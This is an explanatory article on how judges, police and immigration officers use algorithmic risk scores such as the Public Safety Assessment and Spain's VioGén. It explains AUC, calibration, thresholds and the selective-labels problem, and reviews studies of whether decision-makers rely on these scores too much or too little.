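# Deference to automated risk scores in courts, clinics and workplaces, and the checks on it

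## What a risk score is and how deference to it is measured

A risk score is a number that estimates the chance of a future event, such as a new arrest or a cardiac arrest on a hospital ward, or of a hidden condition, such as an undiagnosed disease. A fixed procedure computes it from recorded facts about a person. Judges in the United States receive risk scores at bail, sentencing and parole hearings. Doctors and nurses see them in patient records, and employers see them attached to job applications. In most of these settings, the score is advice and a person still makes the decision.

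Deference means giving a score weight in a decision because of its source, without checking the reasons for it. This is often sensible, as when people trust a thermometer without recalibrating it. But people can make the mistake of deferring to a wrong score when their own information would have led to a better decision, or of refusing to defer to a correct one. To find out which mistake is more common, a researcher has to know what the score means and what would have happened without it.

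Risk scores predict different outcomes. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, estimates whether a defendant will offend again. Static-99R estimates whether a man convicted of a sexual offense will commit another. A hospital deterioration score estimates whether a patient on a ward will soon need intensive care, suffer a cardiac arrest or die. A hiring match score estimates how well an applicant suits a job, and can predict anything from a recruiter's approval to a good performance review.

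### The Public Safety Assessment, from record to recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is easy to follow from start to finish because its formula is public and short. Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy, built it for the hearing soon after an arrest where a judge decides the terms on which a person may go home before trial. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that the original data covered roughly 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions.

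The tool covers three outcomes. Failure to appear means missing a hearing in a way that leads the court to issue a warrant or take a similar step. New criminal arrest means any arrest while on release, and new violent criminal arrest means one for a violent offense. Because the last two outcomes count arrests rather than offenses, they miss people who offend without being caught and include people arrested by mistake.

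The formula uses nine facts, all about age, the current charge or the criminal record. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which runs the program that publishes the tool's rules, lists the points in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

| Fact on record | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offense is violent | – | – | 2 |
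| Current offense is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1, or 2 if three or more | 1, or 2 if three or more |
| Missed court in past two years | 2, or 4 if more than once | 1, or 2 if more than once | – |
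| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The points come from logistic regression, a statistical method that relates the odds of a yes-or-no outcome to several facts at once. For each fact, it gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds rise when the fact is present. Dr. Lowenkamp, one of the tool's developers, is quoted in a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019) as saying that he and his colleagues then rounded the odds ratios to make scoring easier and the tool more general. This process does not involve machine learning. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on courts, finds that most criminal risk tools now in use rely on the same older kind of statistics.

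A 21-year-old man arrested for shoplifting, for example, might have another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction and one missed hearing last year. He gets 4 points (1 + 1 + 2) for failure to appear and 7 points (2 + 3 + 1 + 1) for new arrest. A conversion table turns each total into a scaled score from 1 to 6, which gives him a 4 for failure to appear and a 5 for new arrest. He has 2 points for violence, and the "violence flag" requires at least 4, so he is not flagged. If he were 23 with the same record, his new-arrest score would be 4.

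Some of this conversion is based on data. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study of the PSA in Multnomah County, Oregon, reports that the developers grouped people with 3 failure-to-appear points with those who had 4 because they saw no difference in how often the two groups missed court. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand and requires a report that shows the three results separately, alongside the person's answers on all nine factors.

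A Release Conditions Matrix links the scores, which don't themselves tell a judge what to do, to levels of supervision. Each locality draws up its own matrix, a grid with one score along each side and a level of supervision in each box. In Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, the levels range from release with no added conditions to regular reporting. The grid leaves out detention because, by law, that must be decided at a separate hearing. The guide calls the conditions in the boxes "presumptive", meaning a starting point for the judge, and says they are not "recommendations".

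Local practice is less strict. In Multnomah County, Lovins and Magnuson report, staff look up the person's box and send the arraignment judge a recommended level of monitoring. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a formula combines the PSA scores with some local policy choices to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. The Davis County matrix in Utah State Courts' *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* documents labels its two top release levels "high risk". An Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research handout in Fresno County, California, instead gives a success rate, such as 89 percent for the lowest failure-to-appear score. Experiments have tested whether this kind of rewording changes decisions.

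Local policy therefore sets the label and the recommendation, while the score comes from a national formula, so two people with identical scores can be released on different conditions in different courts. The guide gives the example of someone with no criminal history who faces a first-degree violent charge. That person scores very low on the PSA, and the grid alone would assign the least restrictive level. Many localities therefore add a rule for serious charges that bypasses the score.

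### Base rate, AUC, calibration and threshold

Severson and colleagues compared PSA scores with what happened in 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico, and their figures show how four ideas differ.

The base rate is how common the event is in the whole group. About 24 percent of the New Mexico defendants missed court, about 20 percent had a new arrest or charge, and about 6 percent had one for violence.

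AUC, short for area under the curve, measures ranking. Pick at random one person who missed court and one who did not: the AUC is the chance that the one who missed court has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The New Mexico study found 0.713 for failure to appear, 0.678 for new arrests and 0.584 for the violence flag. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools in which the values ran from 0.64 to 0.73, so the PSA's two main scales are ordinary for the field. (Whether 0.65 beats an experienced judge is a separate matter, and a contested one.)

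An AUC measures only how well a score ranks people, so it doesn't show how likely an event is. Halving every predicted probability would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 10 percent of people with a predicted chance of 10 percent will have the event. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration.

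A PSA score is a rank, so to learn what a 5 means, someone has to look up what happened to other people who scored 5. In New Mexico, 10 percent of people with the lowest failure-to-appear score missed court, as did 51.5 percent of those with the highest, a 6. In Multnomah County, the rates were 14.5 and 43.2 percent. The two places differ in their mix of charges and in how they count a missed hearing, so the exact gap shouldn't be given much weight, but a 6 clearly does not correspond to one fixed probability. According to the guide to the matrix, a place adopting the tool will not know its own rates until it has used the tool for a while. The 21-year-old man's new-arrest score of 5 is near the top of the scale, but in New Mexico 66 percent of people with that score had no new arrest or charge.

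Rare events make the gap between label and outcome wider still. Here is the New Mexico violence flag, scaled down to 1,000 people.

| | New violent offense recorded | None recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 16 | 112 | 128 |
| No flag | 41 | 831 | 872 |
| Total | 57 | 943 | 1,000 |

Of the 128 people with a flag, 112 (87 percent) had no new violent offense on record before their cases closed. The flag also missed 41 of the 57 people who did have one. It has some predictive value, since 12.7 percent of the people with a flag had a violent outcome, compared with 4.7 percent of those without. But a judge would be wrong to take "flagged for violence" to mean that a person will probably commit a violent offense.

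A weak tool is only part of the reason. Few people have a violent outcome, so even a small error rate among everyone else produces many false alarms. A much better flag might catch 80 percent of the people who go on to violence and wrongly mark only 20 percent of the rest. It would flag 46 of the 57 and 189 of the 943, and four out of five flagged people would still have no violent outcome.

The same table shows why plain accuracy is a poor measure. The real flag sorts 847 of the 1,000 people correctly. Flagging nobody would be useless, yet it would sort 943 correctly.

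A threshold is the point on the scale where the label or the recommended action changes. For the violence flag it is 4 points. Lower it to 3 and the flag will catch more of the 57 and mark more of the 943; raise it and both numbers fall. No amount of data settles where to stop, because the answer depends on how bad each error is. Write $H$ for the harm of releasing, without precautions, a person who then commits the offense, and $W$ for the harm of restricting a person who would have done nothing. If the restriction works, it is worth imposing on someone with probability $p$ when

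$$p \times H > (1-p) \times W, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{W}{W+H}.$$

Someone who thinks a needless restriction and a missed offense are equally harmful should act only when the risk is above 50 percent, while someone who thinks the missed offense is nine times worse should act above 10 percent. In the New Mexico figures, the flagged group has 112 people without a violent outcome and 16 with one. Imposing strict conditions on everyone flagged therefore means accepting seven needless restrictions for each violent offense the conditions might, at best, prevent. A reasonable person can accept or reject that trade. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative, and the arithmetic supports them, because someone still has to decide how to weigh the two harms.

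Multnomah County chose to keep the flag out of the report that judges see. Its validation study later found that 10.1 percent of people with the flag were rearrested for a violent offense, compared with 5.8 percent of people without it. The flag's AUC was 0.524, barely above the 0.5 that guessing would give.

### Agreement and influence

The easiest way to measure how far people follow a score is to count how often their decisions match its recommendation. This measure, called agreement, is nearly always the one a court or hospital has available, but it is weak evidence of deference.

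Suppose a judge's decisions match the tool in 70 of 100 cases, and she would have made the same decision in 65 of those 70 without seeing the tool, because she read the same criminal record and drew the same conclusion. Agreement is 70 percent, but the score caused the match in only 5 cases. If it pushed no decision away from a match, its influence, meaning the share of decisions that would have been different without it, is 5 percent.

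A change in agreement is a net figure, so the score's influence can be larger. A judge who distrusts the tool may react against it and set bail for a defendant she would otherwise have released. If the score had moved 12 of the 100 decisions toward the recommendation and 7 away from it, agreement would still have risen from 65 to 70, but influence would be 19 percent.

These numbers are close to those from a randomized trial in Dane County, in which the judge saw the PSA report in some cases and not in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the trial. The researchers knew the PSA's recommendation in every case. The judge's decision matched it in 659 of 943 cases (70 percent) without the report and in 716 of 948 (76 percent) with it, a difference of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. Because decisions often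 matched the recommendation even without the report, the 76 percent figure alone does not show how often the judge followed the PSA.

Even the 70 percent agreement rate overstates how closely the judge's decisions tracked the formula, because some matches would occur by chance. In the cases without a report, the judge released people on a signature 75 percent of the time, and the recommendation was a signature 64 percent of the time. If the decisions and recommendations were unrelated, they would still match in 57 percent of cases.

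Influence differs from deference. The PSA report lists the nine factors, and a judge who changes her mind because the list reminded her of a pending charge has weighed a fact without deferring to the score. A judge can also defer completely and show no influence, if he adopts the recommendation without examining it in a case where he would have made the same decision on his own. Researchers cannot identify deference from decisions alone. They also need a record of what people looked at, or an experiment in which the advice is wrong and the evidence against it is easy to see.

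Where people give a number instead of a yes or no, there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A nurse puts a patient's chance of deteriorating at 20 percent, sees a score of 60 percent, and revises her estimate to 30 percent. She has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, so the weight she gave the score is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the score, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

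Asking people for a first estimate can bias the measurement, since a person who has just written down 20 may feel bound to stay near it. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, avoided this by comparing groups. They asked 554 laypeople online to estimate the risk that defendants would break the terms of release, and showed the score to a randomly chosen group of them. For each defendant, they subtracted the average estimate made without the score from the average made with it, then divided the result by the difference between the score and the average made without it. The ratio is unstable when that difference is very small, so they excluded 112 of their 500 defendants.

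An average weight can hide differences between participants. If half of them copy the score and half ignore it, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone had moved their estimate halfway toward it. No single weight is correct, because a more accurate score deserves more weight.

### Right and wrong, followed and overridden

Whether it was a mistake to follow a score depends on whether the recommendation based on it was right, since a probability of 30 percent is neither right nor wrong about one person. A recommendation to release someone is right if the person then returns to court and commits no crime.

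| | Decision-maker follows | Decision-maker overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Score right | Justified reliance | Under-reliance |
| Score wrong | Over-reliance, if the decision-maker's own information pointed the right way | Justified override |

The lower left box includes the condition because some errors are impossible to catch. If a defendant seemed reliable from both the record and the hearing but then vanished, the judge who followed the score made no avoidable error.

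An override rate alone can't show whether people rely on a score too much or too little, because it includes both overrides that correct the score's errors and overrides that introduce new ones. Suppose a score is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two judges each override it 30 times. If the first judge overrides all 20 wrong recommendations and 10 correct ones, she is right in 90 cases, which is better than the score alone. The second judge can't tell where the errors are and overrides 6 wrong recommendations and 24 correct ones, so he is right in only 62 cases.

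His record shows both under-reliance and over-reliance, and changing how often he overrides will not fix both. With 10 overrides, he would discard 8 good recommendations and follow 18 bad ones. With 50, he would discard 40 good ones and follow 10 bad ones. He could be sure of avoiding under-reliance only by never overriding, and over-reliance only by always overriding. It matters which cases people choose to override, and the override rate does not measure that.

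Psychologists call the tendencies behind the two faults automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, without adequate checking. Green and Chen describe its two typical errors. In a commission error, a person follows the system without considering information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person fails to notice that the system has gone wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a human's. Both terms describe how people treat advice, so the same person can show automation bias when busy and algorithm aversion after a conspicuous failure.

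### Outcomes that nobody sees

That table is hard to fill in with real cases because the decision itself determines which outcomes can be observed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose the recommendation is release, but the judge sets bail that the defendant cannot pay. Because he waits in jail, nobody will ever know whether he would have come to court, so nobody can say whether the override was wise.

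The problem also distorts checks on the score. If judges detain the high scorers who look most dangerous in ways the record misses, the high scorers they release will be less dangerous than high scorers in general, and the score will seem to overstate the risk. Conditions of release can also distort the results, since close supervision may keep a person out of trouble. In the New Mexico study, courts had ordered supervision for 39 percent of the sample. The study describes its sample as released defendants only, but its table lists 83 percent as released. If the table is right, some of the people with "no new violent offense" had little chance to commit one, and the 87 percent above is somewhat too high.

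Employers face this problem because they never find out how the applicants they rejected would have worked. Similarly, when nurses respond to an alert and the patient stays well, the hospital can't tell from the record whether the alert was false or the nurses prevented a crisis.

Showing the score in a random selection of cases avoids part of the problem. Because chance decides which cases include a score, the two groups of cases should be alike, and a difference in decisions is the effect of providing the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that this design can also be used to tell whether the score reduces mistakes, even though the total number of mistakes stays unknown. Suppose that among 100 people in each group, an unknown number $N$ would do fine if released on a signature. The judge releases 60 of them without the score and 63 with it. The number of people needlessly required to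 post bail is then $N - 60$ without the score and $N - 63$ with it, which is three fewer whatever $N$ is. Failures among those released can be observed directly, so the change in both kinds of error can be calculated.

The method requires that the score affect the outcome only through the decision. The comparison is invalid if the judge tells the defendant his score and he behaves differently because of it. The experiment may also understate the effect, because a judge who has read a few hundred PSA reports may start adding up the points in her head when she isn't given one.

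Where nobody will agree to randomize, researchers can look for a jump in decisions at a cutoff score. If the label changes from "moderate" to "high" at 70, people who score 69 and 71 are nearly the same, so a sudden difference in how judges treat them is the effect of the label or of the recommendation that comes with it. The finding applies only to people near the cutoff, and it leaves out any general effect of the score on decisions, because people on both sides have one. The method also works best on a finely graded scale. The PSA's violence scale, for example, is coarse. It flags people with 4 points but not those with 3, and the extra point may be for a pending charge or an old violent conviction, which a judge could well have treated as a reason for caution without the flag.

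## What judges do with risk scores

American judges often depart from the recommendations that come with risk scores, and showing them a score changes a modest share of their decisions. It is harder to establish whether they depart in the right cases. One randomized trial found that the score left the judge's error rate roughly unchanged. In a study of 62 judges in another city, most did worse by overriding than the score alone would have, and a few did better. Some police and immigration officers, by contrast, hardly ever override the scores they are given.

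### The trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomized trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, which enrolled cases from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. Clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't see the pending numbers, so they couldn't steer a case into either group.

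Besides the printout, the judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defense lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or the criminal record.

The analyses so far cover 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of those enrolled, and use only each person's first hearing. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that the same judge decided cases with and without the report. The trial is therefore good evidence about how the report affected decisions in one courtroom, but much weaker evidence about judges in general.

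The judge released 705 people on a signature in each group, out of 943 without the report and 948 with it. The judge's decisions did change with the report, but in two directions that cancelled out.

| Judge required cash bail when | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| the formula recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| the formula recommended a signature | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

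These changes did not make the decisions measurably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in needless bail orders or in releases followed by a missed hearing, a new arrest or new violence. They describe the estimates as relatively precise, so a large improvement is unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one.

Imai and colleagues also found hints that the report affected women and men differently. With the report, judges released 84 percent of women on a signature, compared with 79 percent without it. For men, the share was 72 percent with the report and 74 percent without it. Differences this small could be due to chance, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

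### The formula and a language model without the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues had to infer whether the court would have done better to let the formula decide, because no group in the trial worked that way. Where the judge and the formula agree, they make the same mistakes, so only the disagreements matter to the comparison. In the cases without a report, the judge released 195 people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and the court knows how they behaved. In another 89 cases, the judge required cash and the formula recommended release on a signature. Nobody knows what those people would have done if released that way, so the researchers calculated a range that covers every possibility.

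Even allowing for that range, the formula alone would have required cash from more people who would have caused no trouble. The difference was especially large for non-white arrestees.

The comparison between the judge and the formula also depends on how much worse one error is than the other. For new violence, the data favored the judge if a needless bail order is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent offense. For missed hearings, the threshold was 1.63. Below those values, the data didn't show which did better. For example, the trial doesn't settle the question for someone who thinks a missed violent offense is nine times as bad as a needless bail order, a ratio of 0.11. The formula never came out clearly ahead at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

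They then looked for cases in which following the formula would help, and found that it would only when a person had fairly high scores for both missing court and being arrested again, along with the violence flag. Showing the report only in the best-chosen cases would have reduced the error rate for new arrests by only about one case in a hundred.

The researchers ran the same test on Llama 3, an open-source language model. They gave it the facts that go into the PSA and asked it to act as a Dane County judge, choosing between release and cash bail. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and required cash from more people who didn't need it. The test used a single prompt and a model from 2024, which was not given the police affidavit or the lawyers' remarks, so this is weak evidence about what current models would do with a full file.

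The finding against the formula needs a similar qualification, because the formula combines the PSA scores with local policy choices. If those choices were stricter than the judge's, following the formula would lead to more needless bail orders even if the scores ranked people well. A more lenient policy based on the same scores might have done as well as the judge or better.

### Which judges gain by overriding

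In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) designed their study to remove the effect of strictness from the comparison. They examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's own tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A new-arrest score of 6 produced a recommendation to detain, and any lower score produced a recommendation to release.

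The judges overrode 12 percent of the release recommendations and 54 percent of the detention recommendations, or 18 percent of all recommendations. Because detention recommendations were much rarer, the judges were harsher than recommended in roughly 10 of every 100 cases and more lenient in roughly 9.

The score still had considerable influence. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention. The displayed score also changed from 5 to 6 there, so the drop reflects the combined effect of the number and the recommendation.

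To evaluate the overrides, the researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, so a judge's strictness or leniency did not affect the comparison. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, for example, the algorithm would release the 80 percent of those same defendants with the lowest scores. If a smaller share of the algorithm's group would miss court or be arrested, the judge chose worse than the algorithm.

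The selective labels problem arises here too, because some people in the second group were in jail. The researchers addressed it by using the court's rotating shifts, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released was close to the rate for that whole group. The researchers drew a line through the results of all 62 judges and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate the rate for the whole group.

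On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges could have had less misconduct by flipping a coin to choose their overrides.

The better and worse judges overrode at similar rates, at similar points on the risk scale and for defendants who looked similar on paper. An auditor could not have told the groups apart from override rates alone. The two groups also had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

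The better judges seem to differ from the worse ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers trained a second model to predict each group's release decisions from only the facts the algorithm used. It imitated how the judges usually responded to those facts and ignored everything else. The better judges outperformed this imitation, so whatever else they considered was helping them. The worse judges did less well than the imitation of them, which means that the extra information was making their decisions noisier.

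Some of that noise is identifiable. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became stricter after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent offense while on release. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows in a graph that their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points two work periods later. The better judges did not react this way. In the researchers' survey of the judges, the worse group put more importance on demographic factors, including race, and the better group on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

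By law, judges in this city may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so a "bad" override is less likely than in most places to serve some other legitimate aim. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only arrests or only violent arrests. A more serious problem is that the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, so a court couldn't use them to decide who should keep the power to override.

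The Dane County judge did better than the formula and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse, partly because the two studies measured different things. The Dane County comparison includes the strictness of the local recommendation, which Angelova and colleagues remove by fixing the release rate. The judges also worked under different conditions. In the mid-Atlantic city, they usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and which the prosecutor almost never attended. The Dane County judge had a sworn account of the arrest and often heard from lawyers.

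### Agreement and leniency in New York and elsewhere

Judges who work with the same tool follow it at very different rates. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the RAND research institute, examined cases where a tool recommended release. In those cases, 15 percent of judges followed the recommendation less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent. A judge's age, earlier occupation and district predicted some of this variation, but half of it remained unexplained.

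Judges who often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did. Reoffending was no higher among the defendants who came before the judges who released more. If the two groups had similar caseloads, the stricter judges were detaining many people for little or no gain in safety.

This supports releasing more people, but it doesn't show that the lenient judges were deferring to the score. When a tool recommends release, any judge who releases the defendant has followed the recommendation, whatever the reason. Even a judge who released nearly everyone without reading the reports would appear to follow the tool closely.

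New York City's figures show the problem on a larger scale. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025), a John Jay College report, covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool predicts only whether people will return to court, and it recommended release without conditions in 88 percent of these cases. Judges followed that recommendation in 83 percent of misdemeanor cases, 51 percent of nonviolent felonies and 30 percent of violent felonies.

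In nonviolent felony cases, Bronx judges followed the tool's recommendation to release 72 percent of the time, compared with 39 to 43 percent for judges in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. But Bronx judges were also the most likely to release people when the tool advised against it, so their high agreement rate largely reflects their greater leniency.

Judges and a tool can also have a low agreement rate even when they rank people's risk similarly. In violent felony cases, judges released 30 percent of the people recommended for release. The report's totals imply that they released only about 6 percent of those not recommended for release, give or take 5 percentage points because of rounding. So the judges and the tool tended to agree about who posed less risk, but the judges were much stricter about release.

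Goh and colleagues argue that the bar for release is too high and that judges give too much weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which the score already includes. Among people the tool recommended for release and judges released, 90 percent attended every court date. The researchers also found that in violent felony cases with a release recommendation, judges released 26 percent of Black defendants, 32 percent of Hispanic defendants and 43 percent of white defendants, although the tool recommended release at nearly equal rates for the three groups. The gap between Black and white defendants shrank from 17 percentage points to 9 after the researchers accounted for criminal history, charges and other differences.

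The case against the judges is strong but incomplete. The 90 percent figure covers only the people judges chose to release, who may have been safer than those they held. New York law ties pretrial decisions to whether defendants will return to court, but it also requires judges to consider a list of factors, some of which the tool leaves out. Since 2022, that list has included whether the defendant has a history of using or possessing firearms and whether the alleged offense involved serious harm. Goh and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the judges considered the recommendations.

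### Sentencing and the weight of poverty

At sentencing, a judge may want to punish, deter or show mercy as well as prevent new crimes, so a departure from a risk score is harder to call a mistake. Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to steer low-risk people away from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool but also systematically departed from it. The study detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

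The law article *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that the Virginia judges overrode 57 percent of the recommendations to divert someone from prison and 27 percent of the recommendations against diversion. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences than the tool's advice implied, while Black defendants received longer ones. A judge who is lenient toward someone with a job might be acting on a considered view about punishment, but the harsher treatment of Black defendants has no such defense, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias may explain it.

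Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the diversion recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. They assumed that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, which is doubtful if judges imprisoned some of them because of dangers the score didn't capture.

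In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan show how a risk score can change a sentence even when judges don't simply follow it. They gave 340 judges a written case and asked for a sentence of probation, jail or prison. The cases differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included risk information.

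The risk information made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. Skeem and colleagues suggest that it changed what poverty meant to the judges, because a hard life is a reason for mercy when a judge is thinking about blame but a warning sign when she is thinking about risk. This explanation is plausible but inferred, since the experiment tested only whether the sentences changed. The judges were also sentencing in a written case, with no living defendant and no real consequences.

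The changes went in opposite directions for the two kinds of defendant, so averaging over both would have hidden much of this effect. Judges who differ in how closely they follow a tool can produce a similar result. Albright found this in Kentucky, where recommendations for leniency widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

### Whether judges rely on scores too much

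Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that this evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". They point to the null result in Dane County, the high override rates, and Stevenson and Doleac's finding that the Virginia tool's influence declined over time. They say these findings should calm fears that risk tools cause automation bias in court. They add that researchers have studied only a few tools, nearly all in the United States, and that longer studies are needed.

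They are right that these judges do not rubber-stamp the scores, as the override rates show.

| Court | Recommendation | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, with the report | Cash bail | 48% |
| | Release on a signature | 11% |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Detention | 54% |
| | Release | 12% |
| Virginia, sentencing | Diversion from prison | 57% |
| | No diversion | 27% |
| New York City, violent felonies | Release without conditions | 70% |
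| New York City, misdemeanors | Release without conditions | 17% |

A count of overrides doesn't measure how often judges rely too much on risk scores, because it covers only the recommendations they rejected. A judge who overrides 18 recommendations in 100 may still be wrong to follow some of the other 82.

The mid-Atlantic study suggests that this happens. A judge whose overrides are no better than random isn't catching the algorithm's errors, so many of them remain in the decisions where she follows it. The better judges used information in the same kind of report to improve on the score, so at least some of the errors were avoidable.

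A small average effect isn't reassuring either. In Dane County, the judge required cash bail more often when the PSA recommended it and less often when it didn't, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The overall error rate could have looked just as flat if one of those changes had been a mistake and the other an improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and cases where it didn't, and found no clear sign that the PSA report helped the judge override its recommendations correctly.

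The decline in Virginia may have happened because judges learned where the tool was weak or because they drifted back to old habits. Only the first explanation would mean they had become better at using it.

A judge may also override a score because she is deferring to somebody else, so a high override rate does not necessarily mean that judges are thinking independently. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers recommended departing from the algorithm in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favor of detention. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

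The evidence that judges rely too little on risk scores is stronger, at least in the mid-Atlantic city, where the typical judge would have done better by following the algorithm's ranking. In Dane County, many of the judge's overrides spared people needless bail. Pushing judges to follow their tools more closely might therefore have helped in the mid-Atlantic city but done harm in Dane County.

### Officials who rarely override

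Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a man who has abused his partner will do so again. The score determines how much protection the woman receives. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers give women with the highest scores an alarm button and make occasional, discreet checks on those with the lowest. An officer who thinks the danger is greater can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic score in 95 percent of cases.

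The same figure appears in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit that Eticas began in 2021. Spanish officials gave it again to the New York Times for an investigation that Malaysia's The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). All three sources may be repeating one old measurement, so their agreement doesn't necessarily confirm the figure.

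Eticas concludes that Spain is leaving the decision to an algorithm. The 95 percent figure can't establish that, because it measures how often officers agree with the algorithm, not how much it influences them. If officers can adjust their answers on the form to get the score they want, some disagreements will also never be recorded as overrides.

The Times report cites a count by Spain's Interior Ministry of at least 247 women killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after VioGén had assessed them. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. Some of those scores had terrible consequences. But when killings are this rare, many of the victims will come from the low-risk group if that group is large, even if the score ranks people well. To show that officers relied on VioGén too much, a review would have to establish what each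 officer knew and whether it pointed to greater danger than the score did.

*Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers of U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) almost never overrode their tool's detention recommendations to release someone. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode such recommendations more than half the time.

Lack of time can't fully explain the difference, since those judges held hearings of under five minutes and still overrode 18 percent of recommendations. Experience doesn't always make people more independent, either. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early years, told ABC News that officers who have used the tool a lot tend to trust it. In Virginia, by contrast, the tool's influence on judges fell as they gained experience with it.

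Defaults seem a more promising explanation. A VioGén score leads to a set of protective measures unless an officer makes the effort to change the score. A judge has to issue an order in every case, so overriding the report's recommendation takes little extra work. This would explain why Spanish officers rarely raise a score, though it probably doesn't fully explain ICE's pattern.

The law article suggests that ICE officers may lack the independence to decide for themselves. Judges have that independence, and courts defend it. In Cook County, Illinois, court-watchers reported that judges often detained people with low risk scores. WTTW's *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk* (2026) reports that the chief judge's office called it misleading to judge the law's consistency by the percentage of such people detained, and said that judges and prosecutors were using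 the discretion the law gave them. A police commander or an immigration supervisor would probably not respond this way to a report that officers were ignoring their tool.

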